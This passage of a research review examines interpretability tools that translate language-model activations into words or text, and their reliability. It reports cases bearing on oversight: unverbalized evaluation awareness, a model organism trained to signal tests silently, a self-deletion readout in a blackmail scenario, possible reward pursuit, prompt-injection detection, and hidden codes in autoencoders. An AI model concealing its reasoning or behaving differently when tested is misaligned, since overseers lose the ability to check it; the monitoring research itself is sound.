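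The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the unfinished sentences as questions or instructions that ask for only the answer. With the Jacobian lens, the success rate on Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% on the full set of original sentences to between 0.3% and 4.2% on the rewritten ones. Gemma-3-12B did best with a direct question, at 56%, and Llama-3.1-8B with an explicit instruction, at 43%. The model may not form the concept under some wordings, or it may form it where the lens fails to find it, so a missing phrase is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

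### Replacing one phrase with another

Gong, Huang and Wang tested whether these directions reflect more than the wording of the prompt. They removed the direction of the prompt's own concept from the activations and added the direction of its partner concept. A direction that reflected only the wording would be unlikely to change the answer in a predictable way. They counted a replacement as clean when the partner's answer entered the model's ten most likely outputs and the original answer left them. This happened in 16 to 59% of trials with Concept Lens, 1 to 10% with their template lens, and at most 2% when they added a random direction.

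Adding the partner's direction alone brought the partner's answer into the top ten in 20 to 58% of trials, which mainly shows that the direction can steer the model. Removing the original concept's direction alone comes closer to testing whether the model was using it in its original computation. The original answer then stayed in the top ten in only 30 to 43% of trials, so the model probably relied on something along that direction. But the random control covered only additions, so some of the drop could be general damage that removing a random direction would also cause.

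The template lens's poor result is surprising, given how well it did on Tchaikovsky and Beethoven. The two studies used different models, templates, edits and definitions of success, so comparing them doesn't show whether the template lens is unreliable or the newer version is weaker.

Gong, Huang and Wang also give examples of readouts that no single token could express. In one pair of conversations, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in Concept Lens's readout when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same remark was sincere. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle. Concept Lens favoured "youngest person" on the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" on the other. The researchers conclude that the model had detected the contradiction without mentioning it. The readout supports this,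 but they did not remove the phrase's direction to see whether the model's behaviour depended on it.

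## Describing internal states in free text

Concept Lens and the template lens return words and short phrases. Other methods have a language model write sentences about an activation. Sentences can express relations that a list leaves out. For example, a list of "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book" doesn't show who lent the book. But a language model can write something plausible about almost any input, so a fluent description may come more from the model that wrote it than from the activation.

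### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, let a model describe its own activations without extra training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, explain the procedure, which is much the same for both:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The color of x is".
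3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the activation at x with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The remaining layers process the saved activation as if it belonged to the second prompt. They cannot access the original text, so anything in the answer about that text either came from the activation or was a guess.

The answer can be of any length, and the method needs almost no preparation. However, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that the answer doesn't come with a direction in activation space that researchers could add or remove to test it. The answer also doesn't show what stance the model takes toward a concept. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Patchscopes to measure how strongly a model encodes competing answers. It counts any description that mentions Paris, even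 "not Paris", as evidence that the model encodes Paris, but not as evidence that the model believes Paris is correct.

### Activation oracles

An untrained model often handles such prompts badly, so later methods train the describing model. An early version, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains it on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples of three kinds:

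- questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it should take, with activations from the conversation
- yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The result is an activation oracle, a model that takes activations and a question in ordinary language and writes an answer. It receives each activation v at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

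new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the placeholder's own activation and |h| is its length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have the same scale.

Oracles trained this way recovered some secrets that other models had learned to withhold. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

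Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe two more problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Answers are often too vague to be wrong, and an oracle can succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and then answering as anyone with the text could. To discourage text inversion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not easily be answered from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

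An oracle's scores can contain useful information even when its answers are wrong. On a yes/no question about sycophancy, one oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one 83% of the time.

Repeating a question also helps. When an oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its single answers were correct. Bauer and colleagues then asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. They kept answers for only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were correct. The filter removes unstable guesses, but it would miss an error that the oracle makes every time.

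### Natural language autoencoders

A question gives an oracle a hint about its answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic presented in May 2026, need neither questions nor labelled answers. *Natural language autoencoders* describes them as converting an activation into text and the text back into an activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models for this. The verbalizer V writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild h from z alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where h comes from. Training reduces the average of

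| h − R(z) |²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 is what the reconstructor would get by always returning the mean activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. The researchers therefore start with a warm-up, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes short analyses of many passages. The verbalizer learns to produce these analyses from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from its warmed-up state. Some early runs without the warm-up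 ended in garbled text even as FVE rose. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the descriptions of its activation already mention a rabbit, which the model then uses as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, so this part of the description was connected to something the model used. But descriptions of the same prompt also quoted a line that the prompt did not contain, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

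NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and a trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues combined free text with the template lens in a method they call the oracle lens, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The template lens needs a separate direction for every entry on its list. Listing every longer phrase is impossible, since a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 5 × 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens. The oracle lens replaces the list with two trained models:

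1. The reconstructor learns to produce a template direction for any phrase. The researchers then freeze it, so it no longer changes.
2. The oracle takes an activation and writes K phrases of N tokens each. Reinforcement learning rewards it for phrases whose directions, added together, come close to the activation.

Written as a formula, with r(z) for the direction that the frozen reconstructor gives to phrase z:

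h ≈ a₁ r(z₁) + … + a_K r(z_K), with every a ≥ 0

A least-squares fit sets how much each phrase contributes to the sum. This is the same kind of sum as in the J-space, but with phrases instead of tokens.

After training, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance in the assistant's turns of held-out transcripts. Because of the whitening, this figure isn't on the same scale as the FVE of an NLA or the 10% ceiling for the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues say that the oracle lens reconstructs activations considerably less accurately than NLAs.

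Most of their examples use ten phrases of four tokens each. In one prompt, a user mentions a dangerous dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and then makes another request. At the first word of that request, before the assistant has replied, the phrases include "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". In another prompt, a function removes entries from a Python dictionary while looping over it, which makes the program crash. At the indentation before the function's last line, the oracle gives "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". These phrases identify both the mistake and the resulting error message, while a list of single tokens could only suggest them.

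At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the coming text. After "for k" in a piece of code, the oracle gives ", v in list(d.items()". At line breaks, full stops and other boundaries, the phrases often read as comments on the situation. When an email in one transcript announces that an AI system will be wiped, the longer phrases at the email's timestamp include "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Continuations sampled from the model at that point contain only text such as "2 hours ago". In the buggy function, the sampled continuation is just "return d".

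The reward is the same at every position, so Gurnee and colleagues presume that the difference lies in the activations. This seems likely for the subject matter, since comments about deletion would not rebuild an activation unrelated to deletion. The evidence for the exact wording is weaker. The direction for "my own deletion" probably overlaps with the one for "the deletion of an AI system", and the model might represent the event without relating it to itself. The published examples are also a selection, with the most interesting phrases highlighted.

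### Answers from the describing model's own knowledge

All these methods use a describing model that has already learned a lot about the world. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Concept Lens) tested whether this knowledge can override the activation. The team gave a model a text such as "Here is a purple broccoli", saved the activation at "broccoli", and inserted it into a question asking whether x was green or purple. The faithful answer is purple, but models often answered green.

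The test covered four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared nouns for which the model strongly preferred one colour with nouns for which it did not. Faithful answers were 18.84% less common for the nouns with a strong preference (11.84 to 28.47% across models). For those nouns, Patchscopes gave the faithful colour only 23 to 48% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The comparison with the other nouns makes it less likely that the activations simply failed to record the colour.

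Gong and colleagues also propose a correction, BALOR. They ask the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the inserted activation, which shows what the model would answer from habit, and then combine the two sets of scores:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with activation − α × score with the word

Suppose the activation gives green a score of 2 and purple 1.5, while the word gives green 3 and purple 0.5. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 1 for green and 2.5 for purple. On Llama3-8b, the correction raised the share of faithful colour answers from 23% to 56%.

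However, the less usual colour was the right answer in every case in this test. An activation with no colour information might score both colours at 1, and the correction would turn that into −1 for green and 1.5 for purple. The corrected scores would therefore favour purple without evidence. A fairer test would include ordinary green broccoli.

Li and colleagues asked more broadly whether descriptions convey anything that the input text doesn't already provide. They first repeated six tests from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency, and added a baseline that answered from the text alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the text.

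They then built a test whose answers were not in the text. They invented people, wrote biographies giving each a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on them. The describing model, which was not trained on the biographies, received activations from prompts about these people and had to state their attributes. The table gives the percentage accuracy for country of origin with Llama.

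| Version of the test | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical for the person's name | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Same attributes, shuffled among people | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT may have scored 72% by inferring countries from names rather than by reading the target model's internal states. When shuffling broke the link between names and countries, its score fell to 3%. Its descriptions then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, even though the target model had learned only the shuffled ones.

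In a reversed test, only the describing model had learned the invented facts, so a faithful description of the target model would score zero. Patchscopes scored 24 to 50% and LIT 12 to 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of this. But even those guesses came from the describing model, because the target model had never encountered the list of values.

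These results are strong evidence that descriptions can come from the wrong model, but weaker evidence that activations contain private knowledge that the methods miss. A probe that Li and colleagues trained on activations from a larger version of the invented dataset was only 18 to 38% accurate, so the facts may be hard to find in the activations with any method.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data. The best oracle, for Claude Haiku 3.5, reached only 35%. The oracles had not been trained on the invented people, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

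### Why good reconstructions can come with false claims

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to produce a description with enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this apparent safeguard tests only whether the text is sufficient for rebuilding the activation. It does not test whether the text is faithful, meaning that its claims about the activation are true.

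*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured the gap on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Activations rebuilt from its descriptions scored 84% of the way from chance to a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. Most details could be true or false without affecting the score, so training did little to correct them. The 2% is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%.

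False claims can even improve the score. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "Paris" when the text is about Rome. The reconstructor trains alongside it and can learn that "Paris" means Rome, so a false sentence produces a good reconstruction. Dingeto found such private codes in all five standard runs on artificial data, where the right description was known exactly. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

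Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and they found little evidence of codes. But a paraphrase that keeps the word "Paris" would also keep the code in this example, so their test can't rule it out. Dingeto's evidence is also limited because the codes appeared only in small artificial settings. In the released NLA, the problem was that details did not affect the score.

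Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than NLAs because its reconstructor is trained in advance and then frozen. This should prevent the oracle and reconstructor from developing a shared code, but the oracle could still produce a false phrase whose direction happens to fit. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a measured rate of false phrases.

Scoring a description by how well a reconstructor can rebuild a single activation from it can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. But if the reconstructor outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 for one of the remaining activations and 4 for the other, an average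 of 2. Without the description, the same output has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the true description earns no extra reward.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify right, so it earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness from training and limited the growth of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues caution that it may still reward unsupported wording, because the score depends on predicting activations, not on whether each claim is true.

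An NLA's descriptions also depend on where its training starts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares NLAs that start from plausible guesses about a text with NLAs that start from deliberately bad ones, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. According to Lek and colleagues' summary of the results, the NLAs reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their descriptions differed in plausibility. Very different descriptions can therefore allow similarly accurate reconstruction.

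### How often descriptions confabulate

Lek and colleagues also measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model judge split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. Another used only the description to answer questions about the text's topic, tense and other features. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description these claims take up |
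|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The descriptions are useful even though most of their claims fail the check. One source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicates that the text reveals someone's real name, but gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble "Grizzell", which may be why they help the reconstructor.

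Lek and colleagues then trained their own NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of such claims in their NLAs for Claude. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different target models and judges, but more training did not reduce the rate in either study.

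The rates in the table come from a judge that compares each claim with the text, not with the activation. If a model privately suspected that a user was testing it, and the NLA reported this correctly, the judge would count the claim as unsupported. The rates show that NLAs are unreliable about the wording and details of a text, but not how often they are wrong about a model's unspoken reasoning, which nobody can currently check directly.

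### The case for using them anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable, and recommend reading descriptions for their themes. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA identified the dynasty correctly but named a historical source that the text never mentions. Across many texts, general claims were accurate more often than specific ones, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

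The researchers use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, sometimes before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Because the training data confirmed the problem, the finding didn't depend on every sentence in the descriptions being true.

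They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, since the question suggests an answer. This is a real advantage over activation oracles, though the verbalizer's own biases can still suggest one. Those biases could also make it repeat a false claim across neighbouring activations, because these have much in common. The researchers tested repetition only on claims about the input text, so its value is uncertain for claims about what a model is thinking.

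## Word lists that a person must interpret

A free-text description can contain claims that the describing model made up. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by returning only tokens, but a person must still interpret them. Two of the most striking findings in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* depend heavily on this interpretation. "BUT" appears in the lens output after researchers make Claude choose an option it disfavours, and "damn" appears when they tell it not to think of something. The experiments only partly support reading these words as an objection and as frustration.

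### "BUT" after a disfavoured choice

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food costs low. Where Claude had a clear preference, they wrote the beginning of its answer themselves, so that it started by choosing the other option. They then applied the Jacobian lens right after the words "Option A" or "Option B". For comparison, they also began answers with:

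- the option Claude preferred
- a choice that plainly didn't suit someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner opting for higher food costs
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city

"BUT", in capitals, was much stronger after the disfavoured option than in any of these controls. It was also much stronger than in the base model (Claude before its training as an assistant) given the same text. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were less specific to the disfavoured option, because they also appeared after the factual errors and the unsuitable choices in both models.

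The controls rule out some simple explanations. "BUT" was weaker after the preferred option, so it does not only reflect how people write about hard choices. The factual errors did not produce it, so it does not reflect surprise at any text Claude would not have written.

Claude's visible answers gave little sign of a conflict. After a disfavoured option, it argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and unsuitable choices, it argued for the text it had been given in only 3% of cases.

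When the answer conflicts with Claude's stated preference, the activation is more disposed towards the word "BUT". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as an internal objection that the model does not voice. An objection would explain the result, but so would a plan to concede the merits of the other option, as people often do when they defend a weak position. Counting the concessions in the arguments that followed would be an easy first check.

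### "damn" and the forbidden thought

In the other experiment, the researchers had both models copy a sentence about a crooked painting while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The 40 concepts were 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time. A word counted as present if it reached the top five at any token of the copied sentence, at any depth from 38 to 92.

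| Word in the readout | Trained model, told not to think of the concept | Base model, told not to think of it | Either model, told to think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| any word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

The concept itself reached the top five in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction. In the Golden Gate example, the base model's readouts contained "Golden" and the trained model's contained "bridge", but "damn" appeared only in the trained model's.

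The link between "damn" and the instruction is solid. This way of counting gives a word several hundred chances to appear in each trial, but "damn" never appeared when the models were free to think of the concept, even though it had just as many chances. The difference between the two models is also large, but assistant training can't be the only reason "damn" appears, because the base model's rate was 30%.

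The link between "damn" and failure is much weaker. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the word as a trace of the model assessing its own thinking, and call this more speculative than their interpretation of "BUT". They acknowledge that they have not shown whether "damn" results from the failure to suppress the thought or from the instruction in general. The two are hard to separate with their data because suppression failed almost every time, leaving few successes to compare.

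In a related experiment, telling the model that a concept was irrelevant to the task kept the concept out of the readout far more often than telling it not to think about the concept. Researchers might be able to use the "irrelevant" wording to check whether "damn" appears mainly in trials where the concept still appears in the readout.

Even if "damn" were clearly linked to failure, that would not show whose frustration it describes. Earlier work cited in the paper found that models use the same directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The word could be Claude's reaction to its own lapse or a prediction of what anyone in this familiar situation would say.

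### From tokens to a claim

Other readouts require the reader to combine tokens. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the readout included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a model's input to take control of its behaviour. Neither "prompt" nor "injection" means this alone, so a reader who doesn't know the term could miss the connection. Combining the two words seems justified here because the rest of the list fits and Claude ignored the search results. Lenses that read whole phrases could make this step unnecessary.

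Nanda had not thought of a prompt injection when first reading the case, so an expert got a new idea from the list, though completing that idea took some expertise.

A single token can also have several senses. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a function that gives a reward for even numbers and a request for a random odd number. It answered 42. The readout contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". "Reward" could repeat a word from the prompt, or it could mean that the model was pursuing the reward. The researchers used a language model to interpret the list, and its output described the evidence as "suggestive but far from conclusive". Nanda also considers "reward" fairly ambiguous.

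The reader, or whoever prepares a figure, also chooses where to look. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the top-ten lists at 25 layers contain 25,000 entries in total, and a few will look meaningful by chance. In the Golden Gate illustration, the researchers picked the layer separately for each panel. The percentages for "damn" don't have this problem because they were computed from the same layers and positions in every trial.

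When Gurnee and colleagues had a language model read these lists, they told it to look for families of related words, treat the list as a bag of ideas, and trust an idea more if it recurred across several layers or nearby positions. This is good advice for people too, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

### Eight of what?

In the question about the animal that spins webs, a readout can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing what there are eight of. A ranked list leaves out binding, which is how a system represents which concepts belong together.

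Suppose one passage describes a spider with eight legs and another describes eight spiders stretching their legs. If a model stored only the three concepts, in equal amounts, both passages would give the same activation:

h = v(spider) + v(legs) + v(eight)

The lens would then return the same scores for both meanings. A reader will choose the first because they know spiders have eight legs, but general knowledge doesn't help with a list such as "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book", since either person could have lent the book to the other.

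Models can answer questions about who did what, so they must represent such relations somehow. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that a model assigns roles to concepts or combines them under a kind of grammar. Their lens can't detect either, so a relation missing from its output may still be present in the model.

Two concepts can also appear in the same list without being related. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying the sentence about the painting. At one token, words for fruit and words for animals alternated down the list. Someone who hadn't seen the instruction might take them as parts of one scene, such as cows in an orange grove. But the overlap was no more than coincidence would produce. When one concept was in the top ten, the other was too with a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.53 when the researchers took the two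 concepts from separate prompts.

When Claude had to think of citrus fruits and also work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer almost never appeared at the same token (0.09, compared with 0.29 for separate prompts). So two concepts appearing together is poor evidence that the model connects them. Likewise, when "bridge" and "damn" appear together, the reader adds the idea that the model is annoyed at having thought of the bridge.

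### Readouts that make no sense

Gurnee and colleagues say most readouts from the middle layers are interpretable, but at some layers and positions they can't make sense of the top tokens. They have not measured how often this happens. They offer three possible explanations: averaging the Jacobians may introduce noise, the activation may hold a concept that has no single-token name, or the list may be meaningful in a way nobody has recognised.

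Some of their other results support the explanation about missing names. A lens returns ten top tokens even for a direction that no token describes. They applied the lens to the directions of sparse autoencoder features, including one that tracks the first digit of a page range in a citation and one that tracks section headings in academic papers. The top tokens had no apparent connection to either feature.

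A word list that looks wrong can also be more informative than the obvious label. One feature was active on technical prose, such as a passage about neutron capture by bismuth-209, and also on hoax papers, April Fools' articles and a staged blackmail scenario. The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which looks like an error to anyone who has seen only the technical passages and might label the feature "technical writing". When the researchers suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, the number of answers in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

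A reader therefore can't tell from an unreadable list alone whether the lens has failed or the list has a hidden meaning. Refitting the lens on a different sample of similar text would help distinguish these cases, since noise from averaging should change and a stable representation should not. Publishing the share of unreadable lists alongside the good examples would give readers a fairer idea of the method.

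### Chinese tokens for "what does it mean"

Nanda's group found some unusual readouts when replicating the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens. At the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", the lens's word list included 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). Soon afterwards, "song" or "poem" appeared. The group suggests that the Chinese tokens mark a step in which the model identifies the type of text.

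The pattern fits this idea. The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They mostly disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:", which removes the ambiguity. But they were also fairly common on ordinary chat messages, and the group has not established whether those were ambiguous.

To test for a causal role, the researchers steered the model by subtracting the tokens' J-lens vectors from its activations. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model listed the nutritional benefits of boiled eggs. Across sets of puns, rhymes and prompts that hint at wordplay, subtraction consistently made the model less likely to recognise the context. Subtracting a random token's vector had little or no effect.

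The group selected the published examples by hand and used the strongest steering at which the model still wrote coherently. Steering that strong could impair the model in ways that a coherence check misses. Removing only the amount of each vector already present in the activation generally had no effect. The researchers think this is because a J-lens vector only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, while stronger subtraction cancels the rest. They may be right, but the same result could occur if the model didn't use these vectors and strong subtraction disturbed something nearby.

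Nanda accepts that the tokens may only indicate confusion or be a side effect of working out the context. The model may also just be predicting a likely next question, because web pages often quote a short, puzzling sentence and then ask what it means.

### What the vocabulary allows a reader to notice

Each of these Chinese phrases is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. In English, "What does it mean" takes four tokens, all common words that would look like filler in a readout. The group suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that a single-token lens can't reveal. Developers generally choose tokens by how often character sequences appear in a body of text, and that choice affects which model states a person can notice.

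Numbers are another example. Many models have a separate token for each digit, so their lenses have no entry for an intermediate result such as 22. Claude has tokens for some multi-digit numbers. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens gives "21", "42" and "49" in the order the calculation produces them. It also gives "doubled" for the multiplication, but nothing similar for the addition of 7. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because no single token means "add seven".

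Nanda's group built an automated search for more tokens like the Chinese ones, using prose, mathematics, questions and conversations. They found fewer than they had hoped, which they blame mostly on being limited to single tokens. One of the better finds was 大概率 ("most likely"), which often appears on questions with several reasonable answers. When the researchers subtracted its vector, Qwen more often committed to one answer. For example, when asked where John went to buy pencils, it named a stationery store instead of listing several kinds of shop.

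The vocabulary can also bias the order of the list, because a token's score depends on the length of its direction as well as on its alignment with the activation:

score = length of token direction × length of activation × cosine similarity

Nanda worries that English tokens may have slightly longer vectors because they are more common. Suppose a Chinese token's vector has length 1 and its English equivalent's has length 1.2. If an activation of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the Chinese vector and 0.50 with the English one, the Chinese token scores 0.55 and the English token scores 0.60. The English token ranks higher even though the activation is closer in direction to the Chinese one.

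An effect of vector length on token rankings would weaken the claim that Claude works in English when it answers a Chinese question. That claim is already less certain because the text used to fit the lens influences the results. Nanda gives no measurements of the length effect, and still thinks the paper's results suggest that Claude represents things in English by default. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity would remove the influence of length. Length alone can't explain "BUT" or "damn", since each token's vector has the same length in the test and in the controls.

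### Limiting the reader's influence

Changing a single detail of the prompt can make a readout easier to interpret, because the reader then knows what caused any difference in the words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone, differing only in the dose. With 1,000 mg, the readout included "safe" and "maximum". With 8,000 mg, it included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

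Blind rating would test the reader's interpretation more directly. Raters could receive the lists from the "damn" experiment in random order, without knowing the instruction or the model, and write down what they think each list means. If their notes disagreed, or fitted both instructions equally well, much of the apparent meaning would come from the reader's knowledge of the experiment.

A language model can read far more lists than people can, but someone has to check its interpretations. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested labels that a language model wrote for neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They sorted the passages that activated a feature most strongly into five groups, and the language model wrote a label for each group. They then generated ten new texts to match each label and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which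 here is the chance that the feature is more active on a matching text than on a random one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the average label scored 0.65 and the best label in each set of five scored 0.85. For sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, the figures were 0.43 and 0.54. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the passages or the labels, scores fell to near chance, so at least some of the labels contained information. They also found that a neuron that earlier work had described as possibly having one meaning responded to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things. Someone could check a lens readout in the same way, by writing new passages that fit the proposed interpretation and seeing whether the same tokens appear.

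Researchers can also fix a list of words before looking at any readouts. This would make the "damn" result more convincing, because the team was looking for whatever appeared besides the forbidden concept and seems to have chosen the word after seeing it. That choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 82% and 0%, but repeating the count on new concepts would remove the doubt.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared fixed word lists with known labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then fitted a Jacobian lens to the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant, and scored the trained model's activations by how much probability the lens gave to certain words. The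 table shows the AUC for predicting the symbol from these scores just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Anthropic's word list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Anthropic's list did barely better than guessing. The longer list, which contrasted words about testing with words about real use, did clearly better, but it was the best of 22 scoring rules at the best of 11 positions, so its figures are probably somewhat too high. The BBH result is also hard to interpret, because the prompt's first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

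The choice of words may be part of the problem. Anthropic's score for suspicion of a test uses "fictional" and "simulation", which suit invented scenarios, but the trained model mostly reacted to questions that looked like exam questions. When a system prompt reminded it of the rule, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests from HarmBench. A model can recognise an exam question without being disposed to call it fictional. The opposite error is also possible. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "fictional" may appear when a user is discussing a novel, and they suggest having a language model read the context and filter out such cases.

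## Information the model uses but the lens does not show

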